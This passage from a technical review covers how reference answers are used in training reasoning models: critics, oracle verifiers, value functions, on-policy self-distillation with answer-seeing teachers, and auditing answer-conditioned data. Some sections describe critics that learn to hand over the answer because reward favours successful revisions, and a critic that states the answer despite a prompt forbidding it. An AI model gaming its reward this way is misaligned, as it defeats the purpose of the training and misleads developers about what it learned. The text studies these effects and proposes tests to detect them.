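In both studies, fine-tuning on answer-conditioned critiques made little difference to the final result, apart from a small gain for the larger verifier, and most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. *RefCritic* (2025) also found fine-tuning alone insufficient, and added rewards for accurate verdicts and successful revisions. But neither Yang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues compared their critics with one fine-tuned on critiques written without the answer, so the shortfall may be a general limit of supervised training rather than an effect of showing the answer.

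The fine-tuning may still have been necessary. Yang and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, their base model produced almost no usable critiques and often just repeated the prompt or the attempted solution, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward.

### Critics that give away the answer

A critic rewarded for successful revisions gets the same reward whether it explains the mistake or supplies the answer. A critic of Julia's failed solution could write that the three used spoons came out of the combined packages, so the solver should add them back, or it could just write that the package held 10 spoons. Suppose the explanation leads to a correct revision 60% of the time and the bare number 95% of the time. If the critic has the reference in its prompt during reinforcement learning, training will favour the bare number. Without the reference, the critic can supply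 only its own guess, and if it solves 30% of such problems, most of its answers will be wrong.

Xie and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this by hiding the test results from the critic during reinforcement learning and using them only to determine the reward. A critic can still earn that reward by solving the problem itself and giving the solution, which is useful but offers little help on problems it can't solve. Some indirect evidence suggests that their critic does more than this. It improved GPT-4o's results on CodeContests by a relative 23.5%, even though GPT-4o is a stronger programmer than the model they built the critic from. That would be hard to do by passing on its own programs, though a weaker model can sometimes solve problems that a stronger one misses.

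Telling the critic not to reveal the answer doesn't reliably stop it from doing so. Yang and colleagues' prompt forbids mentioning the "correct answer", yet the critique in their published example ends by stating that the correct answer is 56. This critique also gives the calculation behind the number, so a verifier trained on it gets at least some support for the claim.

Developers can test for the problem more directly by searching each critique for the gold answer, excluding cases where the attempt already contains it. They can then delete the answer from the critiques and have the solver revise again. If the success rate falls sharply, the critic was mainly supplying answers. They can also give the solver only the sentence that states the answer. If it does as well as with the full critique, the explanation added nothing. These tests resemble Lee and colleagues' deletion of the line that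 first states the answer, but they apply to feedback instead of solutions. They are less suited to code, where a critic can give away most of a solution without quoting the reference.

### Knowing when to revise

A pipeline can also use the gold answer after training, to decide which responses need revision. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Critique-RL* that many self-correction methods rely at test time on an oracle verifier, such as a comparison with the correct answer. The critic then only has to suggest improvements to responses already known to be wrong. They cite Jie Huang and colleagues' *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) for the finding that such methods tend to stall without the oracle. Xie and colleagues cite the same work for the stronger claim that self-correction without suitable outside feedback can make results worse.

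An oracle that identifies wrong answers can raise accuracy without any reasoning by the model. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option multiple-choice questions right and corrects itself by picking at random an option it hasn't tried. If the pipeline revises only the wrong answers, accuracy rises to 73% after one revision, 87% after two and 100% after three. If the pipeline has no gold answers and revises every response once, accuracy falls to 13%.

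A critic without an oracle therefore needs two skills, judging whether a response is right and suggesting how to fix it. Xi and colleagues found that rewards based only on the revised response don't teach both. They tried three such rewards on grade-school mathematics:

- 1 if the revision is correct, and 0 otherwise
- the change in correctness from the original response to the revision
- 1 for correcting a wrong response, 0.2 for keeping a right one right, and 0 if the revision is wrong

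With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative and left many errors in place. The two rewards had similar effects because they differ only by the correctness of the original response, which the critique can't change. With the third reward, the critic corrected more errors but also caused the solver to abandon more right answers.

A short calculation shows why the third reward has this effect. Suppose that advice to revise fixes a wrong response half the time and spoils a right one half the time, and that the solver otherwise keeps its answer. If the original response is wrong with probability $p$, the critic's expected reward is

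$$\text{revise: } 0.5p+0.1(1-p),\qquad \text{keep: } 0.2(1-p)$$

The critic gets a higher expected reward by advising revision whenever $p$ is above one sixth. It would therefore recommend changing a response that is 80% likely to be right, even though this lowers the solver's chance of a correct answer from 80% to 50%.

Xi and colleagues address this by training the two skills in stages. In the first stage, the critic earns rewards only for judging the original response correctly. In the second, it earns rewards for successful revisions, with a smaller reward for correct judgments and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. Both stages use the gold answer to compute rewards, but the critic's prompt never includes it.

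On the MATH benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter solver solved 36.9% of problems without a critic. With a critic trained by Xie and colleagues' method, it solved 46.1% after revision, and the critic correctly judged 69.3% of the original responses. The two-stage critic raised the solver's accuracy to 48.6% and its own to 82.8%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, a critic trained only by supervised fine-tuning lowered the solver's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%, while the two-stage critic raised it to 56.7%.

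They also repeated the evaluation with an oracle verifier, and every method they compared it with scored higher. Reporting both results is good practice because the difference shows how much a method's success depends on having the gold answer at test time.

### Giving the value function the answer

A value function can use the gold answer without giving the policy any text to imitate. Its estimate enters training through the advantage, which measures how much better a response turned out than the value function expected at that point. In the simplest version, if $s_t$ is the problem and the response so far, $a$ is the gold answer and $R$ is the final reward, the advantage of the next token is

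$$A_t=R-V(s_t,a)$$

Training makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a solver working on Julia's problem has written "12 − 5 − 3 = 4". A value function given the gold answer, 10, can detect that the response will probably be wrong and lower its estimate. Without the answer, it would have to work out the problem first.

The answer doesn't bias the direction of training, because the policy chooses its next token $y_t$ from $s_t$ alone. For any fixed $s_t$ and $a$, the value function's average contribution to the policy's gradient is

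$$\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\,V(s_t,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)=V(s_t,a)\,\nabla\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)=0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting $V$ leaves the average update unchanged, however good or bad the estimate is. A better estimate only makes individual updates less noisy.

This guarantee weakens in a common variant that reduces noise further by replacing part of the final reward with the value function's own later estimates, because errors in those estimates bias the policy's updates. Andrea Baisero and Christopher Amato studied this problem in asymmetric actor-critic methods, where the value function receives more information than the policy. They showed that a value function that sees only the hidden state can bias the policy gradient, but one that also sees the policy's history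 need not. A language model's value function meets this condition if it receives both the gold answer and the response so far, as it does in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

Their August 2026 results suggest that the benefit depends on the amount of data. In their small test, accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier when training was faster, then declined. The researchers had chosen problems that the model could already solve and trained for 1,500 iterations to see whether each method could fit them almost perfectly, so any method that learned quickly was likely to overfit. In a related run, the value function did not see the answer, but a different setting made the policy fit the training problems quickly, and AIME accuracy again peaked early and then declined. This suggests that the faster fitting caused the decline, rather than anything the policy learned from the answer.

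The same 1.5-billion-parameter model trained faster on about 40,300 problems and scored higher on AIME 2025 when the value function had the answer. Official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one.

On open-ended prompts, where a judge scored each response against a rubric, giving the value function the rubric made its estimates more accurate but didn't improve the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for better estimates to matter.

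Explained variance, a common measure of the value function's accuracy, can also be misleading. It is the share of the variation in the value function's targets that its estimates account for. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, explained variance was close to 100% while the policy's training remained unstable. The targets in that run included the value function's own earlier estimates, so they were easy to predict even when the estimates were wrong. When the researchers used the final reward as the target instead, explained variance fell to a believable level and training became more stable.

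## Letting an answer-seeing teacher score the student's own attempts

A value function gives the policy a single number at each point in a response. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), a teacher that sees the gold answer instead gives the student a probability for every possible next token at each point, and the student trains to match these probabilities. Researchers proposed the method in January 2026, and by August Robert and Qader put the number of works in the field at more than two hundred.

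### How the teacher scores an attempt

Training on one problem takes three steps:

1. The student receives only the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. At each position in the attempt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes nothing itself.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities at each position toward the teacher's.

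For a problem $x$ with reference solution $r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,r,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the student's attempt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. A common choice is the forward KL divergence, $\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$, summed over the vocabulary. Minimizing it raises a token's score when the teacher gives that token more probability than the student does, and lowers the score when the teacher gives it less.

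Suppose the student is working on the problem about Julia's spoons. The probabilities below are invented.

| Attempt so far | Next token | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 5 | − | 60% | 10% |
| | + | 30% | 80% |
| | = | 10% | 10% |
| 12 − 5 + 3 = 10. | Wait | 30% | 5% |
| | (end of response) | 70% | 95% |

At the first position, the divergence is $0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3}\approx 0.61$, and the update makes the plus sign more likely. This is a good lesson because the student can find the reason for adding back the three used spoons in the problem. At the second position, the teacher can stop because 10 matches the reference. The student has no reference to compare its 10 with, but the update still makes the student less likely to check.

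OPSD trains the student on its own text, mistakes included, and not on text that a model wrote with the answer in view. This removes the mismatch between the training text and what the student writes itself. But the targets still depend on the reference, so the imitation gap remains.

### Early successes

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. The GRPO and OPSD figures use each method's best checkpoint on each set.

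| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% |

Choosing the best checkpoint inflates these numbers. After a fixed 100 steps, OPSD's gains over the starting models were 5.4, 0.2 and 1.6 points. Each benchmark has only 30 problems, so solving one more problem raises its score by more than three points.

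OPSD needed one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight attempts of up to 16,000 for GRPO. The saving in computing time is smaller than the saving in tokens. Robert and Qader cite a comparison at equal budgets in which an OPSD step on the 8-billion-parameter model took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

Two details of the setup mattered in later disputes. Qwen3 models can write a long trace before answering (thinking mode) or answer without one (direct mode). Zhao and colleagues had the student write its attempts in direct mode and the teacher score them in thinking mode, and they tested the student in thinking mode. They also capped how much any single vocabulary item could add to the loss. They report that the teacher and student disagreed much more about words like "wait" and "therefore" than about mathematical terms, and that without the cap these words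 dominated training and performance collapsed.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used nearly the same method to teach a model new skills without erasing old ones. Their teacher sees an expert demonstration. On a task of choosing the right software tool call, the model solved 42% of examples by itself and 100% with the demonstration in its prompt. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's traces and found valid reasoning in all of them.

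When they trained one model on three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations lost much of each skill once training on the next began. This is likely because the teacher stays close to the original model. Its distribution differed from the original's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model. The tool task also suits the method because the student's prompt contains the tool's specification and the user's request, which should usually be enough to determine the right call.

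### Losses in models that reason at length

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) tested students that wrote their training attempts in thinking mode, with a teacher that saw the full reference solution. The researchers limited attempts to 4,096 tokens in training but allowed 38,912 in the tests, where they sampled 16 responses per problem. All five models got worse on the same three competitions.

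| Model | Before | After OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The short training attempts probably don't fully explain this, because the 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% under the same length limit when its teacher, Qwen3-8B, saw only the problem. When the same teacher also saw the solution, the student fell to 35.0%. This is the clearest evidence that the reference itself can do harm in on-policy training.

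The harm depends on how the student writes its attempts. In another run, Qwen3-4B fell to 53.2% when it trained on thinking-mode attempts but stayed at 59.0% when it trained on direct ones. Showing the teacher only the final answer also did less damage than showing it the full solution. Not every model got worse. After training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, one thinking model lost 1.1 points and another gained 1.6.

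The trained students did as well as the original models or better when the limit was 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but lost their advantage or fell behind when the limit was higher. The teacher could see the solution, and its responses were short and accurate. The students' responses also became shorter, but without the solution they didn't become as accurate.

### Less checking and hesitation

Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause by scoring each attempt with two teachers, one with the solution and one without. In an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait", and the teacher with the solution gave "wait" less than 1% of the student's probability. In an attempt that reached the right answer, the same teacher gave one "but" about 1/300,000 of the student's probability. The teacher without the solution generally supported such words.

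The students' writing changed accordingly. The 1.7-billion-parameter student originally wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate barely changed after training with the larger teacher that saw only the problem (3.79), but fell to 2.54 when that teacher saw the solution. Across the five models, words that signal verification, such as "check", fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens.

These words are the visible part of what Kaur and colleagues call fork suppression. They define a fork as a position where every possible next token has a probability below 25%, so the reasoning could go several ways. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, adding the full solution to the teacher's prompt lowered the median share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. For a related model without a thinking mode, the share stayed near 6%. The researchers say these observations fit the drop in accuracy but don't establish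 its cause.

Zhang and colleagues, who compared teachers with and without the reference, reproduced the reversal in Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B. Training on short direct attempts improved each model after 50 steps, while training on long thinking attempts made it worse, even though the teacher and the references were the same. The suppression of correction words doesn't explain the difference, because the teacher lowered their probability in both kinds of attempt.

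Zhang and colleagues also removed or reduced the loss at correction words. The students used the words about as often as before, and their accuracy didn't improve. The test isn't decisive, because the researchers ran it on direct attempts, where there was no damage to repair. But it does give developers reason to doubt that exempting a list of words will fix the problem.

### Does the reference teach anything?

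Four studies from August to November 2026 tested whether students that improve after training with a reference have learned something from the reference. Each study changed what the teacher saw.

In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) gave some teachers the solution to a different problem. The student, Qwen3-8B, was trained and tested in direct mode. The table shows its average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

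| Teacher's mode | Reference in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.6% |
| Direct | Correct solution | 59.5% |
| Direct | Solution to another problem | 67.6% |
| Thinking | Correct solution | 59.4% |
| Thinking | None | 60.3% |

The gains are large, but the student did no better when the teacher saw the correct solution than when it didn't. This held for both the direct and the thinking teachers, which aren't strictly comparable with each other because their training and sampling settings differed.

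To separate the sources of the teacher's influence, Shrestha and Tessier split the difference between teacher and student into two parts:

$$\log T-\log S=(\log T-\log N)+(\log N-\log S)$$

$T$ and $N$ are the teacher's distributions with and without the reference, and $S$ is the student's. The first part is the effect of the reference. The second is everything else, such as the effect of thinking mode. The students' predictions moved more in the direction of the base model's thinking mode than in that of the reference. However, contexts taken from other problems reproduced much of the alignment with both directions, so this measurement doesn't establish what the students learned either.

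In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain these results by arguing that a privileged teacher works as a switch for thinking. The student reasons at less length when trained toward the teacher and at greater length when trained away from it. Their first piece of evidence is that the cap on the loss can reverse the direction of training.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities, $C$ the set of tokens whose contribution to the loss exceeds the cap, and $Q_C$ the total probability that the teacher gives to those tokens. He and colleagues prove that the capped loss has the same gradient as an ordinary divergence from a different target:

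$$\tilde q(v)=q(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v\notin C]+Q_C\,p(v)$$

With their very small cap, $10^{-7}$, $C$ contains almost every token that the teacher rates above the student. These are the targets for two tokens from the spoon example:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Target under the capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| + (after "12 − 5") | 30% | 80% | 0.8 × 30% = 24% |
| Wait (after the correct 10) | 30% | 5% | 5% + 0.95 × 30% = 33.5% |

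In both rows, the update moves the student away from the teacher. It discourages the correction the student needed and encourages the checking the teacher would have skipped.

Their experiments, all run in direct mode and tested on AIME 2024, fit this account. Without the cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved toward its teacher, its responses shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With the cap, Qwen3-8B moved away from its teacher, its responses grew from 5,800 tokens to about 13,200, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

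He and colleagues then trained students to move away from the teacher. With a gentle version of this method, the three Qwen3 models reached peak accuracies of 39.6%, 65.8% and 73.3%. When the teacher was given solutions to unrelated problems, the models still reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%. With a stronger version, the models generated text until they reached the token limit, and their accuracy was zero by step 60.

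These scores seem to come from recovering ability that the models already had. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the untrained models scored 51.5%, 74.9% and 75.8% on the same competition in thinking mode. The students trained by He and colleagues approached those scores in direct mode but didn't exceed them. Their explanation may also account for much of Shrestha and Tessier's result with the direct teacher, since that experiment used the same tiny cap.

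### Where the studies conflict

However, privileged teachers can sometimes teach knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, where it already wrote long traces and so had less to gain from switching to them. They gave the teacher six versions of each reference, all with the same final answer. The students trained on short direct attempts, and the table shows how much they improved on problems like those in training after 100 steps.

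| What the teacher saw | Average length (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.8 |
| Another problem's final answer | 13 | 1.7 |
| Final answer | 13 | 2.4 |
| Central method and answer | 76 | 2.2 |
| Ordered key steps and answer | 284 | 2.8 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| Narrative summary and answer | 841 | 2.5 |
| Full trace | 4,916 | 2.4 |

Most of the gain occurs without a reference. The polished solution showed the clearest benefit over no reference, an extra 1.3 points, but this difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing six versions. Better evidence that references help is that replacing the polished solution or the key steps with text of similar length from another problem lowered accuracy by about two points. In SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added two points over training without a reference after 50 steps, but by step 100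 every version had fallen below the original model.

An unrelated solution therefore beat the correct one in Shrestha and Tessier's experiment but did worse in Zhang and colleagues'. The difference in test mode probably explains much of the conflict. If a student answers directly, learning to reason at length raises its score by 20 points or more, which can hide a two-point effect. The loss also differed, since Zhang and colleagues used a much higher cap of 0.05.

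Changing how long a model thinks can't supply knowledge it lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues also used self-distillation to teach a model facts about natural disasters that occurred after its training data ended, and the student learned more than it did from ordinary fine-tuning.

The studies agree that a gain over the starting model doesn't show that the student used the reference, and that a fuller reference is not reliably better. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence for the second point by comparing a full solution with much vaguer hints. For Julia's problem, a named strategy might be "work backwards from the final count", a framing "track the number of spoons through each event", and a category "word problem, linear equation". The scores are averages of the best checkpoints on three competitions.

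| What the teacher saw | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

For the two larger students, the framing and the category beat the full solution on average over three training runs. The smallest student did best with the full solution. A category is about 18 tokens and contains little about how to solve the problem, so most of the gain probably comes from something other than the context. The comparison didn't include a teacher without a context, so it can't confirm this.

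Tian and colleagues also found that the full solution changed the teacher's predictions most at every model size, but it produced the best student only at the smallest size. So a developer can't pick a context by measuring how strongly it affects the teacher.

### What to show the teacher

No study has ranked all the options under the same conditions. This ranking combines the experiments above with the theory of the imitation gap and applies to students that write long traces during training.

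| Teacher's extra information | Risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a larger model as teacher | Lowest | Direct: the student improved |
| Feedback that the student could also get in use | Low | Inferred |
| Category, framing or named strategy | Low to moderate | Inferred from tests on short attempts |
| Final answer | Moderate | Direct: smaller losses than with a full solution |
| Worked solution or full trace | Highest | Direct: losses in all five models tested |

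The worked solution is a reasonable choice for short, direct attempts, especially when the student is small. Developers who use hints should check them for leaks. Tian and colleagues found that 1.4% of their named strategies gave away something equivalent to the answer, rising to 4.2% when a smaller model wrote the hints. Cursor already trains its Composer 2.5 coding model with short, targeted hints in the teacher's prompt, according to Kaur and colleagues.

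Feedback suits tasks such as programming. In SDPO, a method described by Robert and Qader, the student writes a program, the pipeline runs it, and the teacher scores the program again with the error message in its prompt. A deployed coding agent can often run its own program and read the same message, so the teacher has less information that the student will never see.

A pipeline can also use the gold answer to select feedback without putting it in any prompt. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a model writes eight critiques of an attempt and revises the attempt with each one. A checker compares the revised answers with the gold answer, and the teacher sees only a critique that led to a correct revision. This may still favour critiques that state the answer, as rewarding successful revisions can.

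Including the student's own reasoning in the teacher's context may also help. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), keeping the student's thinking trace there let reasoning lengthen during training and gave the best accuracy. Removing the trace pushed the length of the thinking toward zero, and replacing the trace with an expert demonstration did so more strongly.

### Which tokens to train on, and when to drop the reference

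Zhao and colleagues' cap prevents a few stylistic words from dominating the loss, but a very small cap can push the student away from the teacher instead of toward it. Developers should therefore track response length and the uncapped divergence between student and teacher. If both rise, the student is probably learning to produce longer reasoning, and the reference answer may be irrelevant.

Training on more of each attempt has shown little benefit so far. For long thinking attempts, Zhang and colleagues tried extending the loss from the first 1,024 tokens to the first 4,096, and separately tried spreading it across the trace. At step 25, both versions had an advantage of less than one point over the original. The advantage appeared to be about four points when the researchers compared selected checkpoints, but those came from step 25 for the new versions and step 50 for the original.

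A teacher without a reference does about as well when it differs from the student in some other useful way, such as being a larger model or scoring in thinking mode while the student answers directly. If the teacher is an identical copy in the same mode, removing the reference makes the two distributions equal, so the initial loss is zero and the student learns nothing. The reference is also necessary when it contains facts that the model doesn't have. In other cases, the controls recommended earlier, with no reference or a meaningless one, can show whether the reference is worth including.

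### Updating a critic while it works

Self-distillation can also train critics. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built critics for agents that improve machine-learning programs by trial and error. Each trial can require an expensive training run, so the critic compares a proposed change with the current program and predicts whether the change will help. The agent then tests only the most promising proposals.

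The critics' initial training included some text written by a model that had seen the answer. Gemini-3.1-Pro first wrote eight critiques of each proposal without seeing how it had turned out. If none predicted the outcome correctly, the pipeline ruled out the model's most common wrong prediction and prompted it for eight more. If these failed too, as they did for 23.9% of the examples, the pipeline revealed the outcome and prompted the model for reasoning consistent with it. Reinforcement learning on new examples followed.

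Bai and colleagues then let the critics keep learning while an agent worked on a task. In the self-distillation version, a teacher copy of the critic sees privileged context and scores the critic's own text. The updates use only the results of trials the agent has already run. The table shows the quality of the agent's final program on four tasks, for critics with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters.

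| Task | Frozen critic (9B / 35B) | Updated by GRPO | Updated by self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality reduction | 49.6 / 38.4 | 50.1 / 42.2 | 50.4 / 51.8 |
| Time-series forecasting | 48.4 / 49.6 | 48.9 / 47.0 | 49.1 / 51.2 |
| Predicting effects of mutations | 48.0 / 49.9 | 47.3 / 49.5 | 51.7 / 50.3 |
| Graph generation | 70.7 / 73.3 | 72.6 / 73.1 | 73.5 / 76.6 |

Self-distillation gave the best result in all eight comparisons, although most of the gains over the frozen critic were below four points. The setting is favourable because the critic keeps judging proposals for the same task, so what it learns from one trial can help it judge later ones, whereas the answer to one mathematics problem rarely helps with the next. The comparison doesn't include a teacher without the privileged context, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the outcomes and how much from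 self-distillation alone.

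## Auditing and repairing answer-conditioned data

A developer who inherits a finished dataset usually can't tell from the text alone which traces came from a writer that had the gold answer. Lee and colleagues measured answer-first rates of 47.4% for traces conditioned on the answer and 26.6% for blind ones. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, 64% of the traces with an early answer would be conditioned, but so would 42% of the rest. The developer should therefore start an audit with the pipeline's logs, and can then compare traces in bulk, check their reasoning, and train on them.

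### Recording what the writer saw

For each item, the audit needs the full prompt used to generate it, the model, the attempt number and a list of everything in the prompt that came from the reference. That could be the answer, a worked solution, a preference label or the output of a failed test. The stored training prompt isn't enough, because pipelines like STaR delete the hint before saving the prompt.

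Data is also answer-conditioned when a model gets the answer indirectly. If one model sees the solution and writes a hint for a second model, the second model's prompt contains part of the answer even though it appears not to include it. When the logs are missing, the cautious choice is to treat the item as answer-conditioned.

### Comparing traces for the same problems

Problems that a pipeline recovers by showing the answer are harder than the others, so their traces would look different even if the writer had never seen an answer. Auditors can isolate the effect of the answer by taking a few hundred problems that the writer can solve blind and having it solve each one again with the conditioned prompt. They can then compare the two sets of correct traces for length, early answers and fragments copied from the reference.

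A difference in style doesn't prove harm. Lin and colleagues report that RAVR makes a model's reasoning less hesitant and improves its accuracy, whereas Kim and colleagues attribute their student models' drop in performance to missing expressions of doubt.

Peng and colleagues developed three more specific measures, which they call anchoring. Let $q$ be the problem, $a$ the reference answer and $c$ the trace. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's own words that appear in the trace:

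$$A_{\text{lex}}=\frac{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\min\big(n_c(w),\,n_a(w)\big)}{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\,n_a(w)}$$

The sums run over content words that appear in the answer but not in the problem. Word $w$ occurs $n_c(w)$ times in the trace and $n_a(w)$ times in the answer, and $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in next-token entropy when the answer becomes visible:

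$$A_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t}\Big[H(\cdot\mid q,\,c_{<t})-H(\cdot\mid q,\,a,\,c_{<t})\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures a model's uncertainty about the next token and is zero when one token is certain. Suppose a trace for Julia's problem begins "Julia's package held". Without the answer, a model might give 10 a probability of 50% and give 4 and 14 a probability of 25% each, so the entropy is

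$$0.5\times1+0.25\times2+0.25\times2=1.5\ \text{bits}$$

With the answer in the prompt, the probabilities might be 90%, 5% and 5%, which lowers the entropy by 0.93 bits to 0.57 bits. After "10 + 5 =", the next token is 15 whether or not the model can see the answer, so the drop there is about zero.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how well the trace predicts the answer:

$$A_{\text{prob}}=\frac{\ell(a\mid q,c)-\ell(a\mid q)}{-\ell(a\mid q)}$$

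Here $\ell$ is the average base-2 log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the score is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If reading the trace raises the probability of a one-token answer from 1/16 to 1/2, $\ell$ rises from −4 to −1 and the score is 0.75.

Sound derivations also make their answers predictable, so these scores are of little use unless compared with scores for blind traces on the same problems. The measures work better for long written responses than for numerical answers. On the spoon problem, any trace that mentions 10 gets a lexical score of 1, whether the model derived the 10 or copied it. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measure the entropy drop at only five points in each trace, which could easily miss a single line that states the answer. For numerical problems, the answer-first rate is simpler and has a known link to the damage.

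### Telling the writer to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues applied the measures to traces that Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote for existing responses to chat requests. One prompt asked only for reasoning that connects the request to the response. Two others told the model not to reveal the response until the end, one in threatening terms. Scores run from 0, roughly the average for blind traces, to 100, and lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

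| Prompt | Answer words in the trace | Entropy drop | Answer predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the request and the response | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the response | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the response, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap but increased the drop in entropy. The earlier explanation, that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid revealing it, draws on a finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more.

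The increase is not very robust. On Qwen3-8B, the entropy drop rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier version of the work used a different entropy measure, and its evidence for the same effect weakened when the researchers recalibrated the measure against blind traces. Two models that judged 500 traces also disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the traces with a hidden response as slightly more answer-driven than the ordinary ones, and GPT-5.4 rated them as slightly less so. It's safer to conclude that hiding the answer doesn't remove the dependence than that it makes the dependence worse.

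### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues propose an alternative, structural skeleton-guided reasoning, which gives the model a plan to follow instead of a prohibition. The model first turns the problem and the answer into a skeleton, which is a list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as plan, infer, evaluate or backtrack, and a short description without specific values. For Julia's problem, the skeleton might be "plan: name the unknown; infer: write the changes as an equation; infer: solve it; evaluate: check the final count". The model then writes the full trace from the skeleton.

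The answer remains visible during both stages, so the reasoning isn't blind. The average entropy drop per sampled token was 0.23 with skeletons and 0.32 with the ordinary prompt, compared with 0.02 for blind traces. Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much information about the answer the skeleton can carry, but the limit is loose for short answers. Four steps with eight possible tags each can carry up to 12 bits, and 10 bits can identify any whole number below 1,000.

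Models sometimes leave out tags or leak the answer into the skeleton, so the researchers also fine-tuned a model to produce the format reliably. The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed after training on traces for 100,000 chat requests. ArenaHard tests open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests conversations with several turns.

| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
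| None (original model) | Not reported | Not reported | 70.0 |
| Connect the request and the response | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Hide the response | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Hide the response, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton, by prompt | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, by a trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Skeletons from the trained writer beat the hiding prompts by roughly 10 points on AIME and by 7 to 8 on ArenaHard. The hiding prompts lowered the student's accuracy mainly in longer conversations, and elsewhere they often helped slightly. A failure this limited is easier to reconcile with the partial success of Lee and colleagues' derive-first instruction.

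Every trained student still did far worse on AIME than the original model. Some of that loss probably comes from the chat data, which contained little competition mathematics. In a smaller test on ArenaHard, students trained on ordinary blind reasoning scored 45.2, or 46.7 when the teacher picked the best of three attempts, compared with 48.2 for prompted skeletons and 55.1 for the trained writer. The skeleton students may also have benefited from better responses, because the references came from several rounds of revision.

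### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

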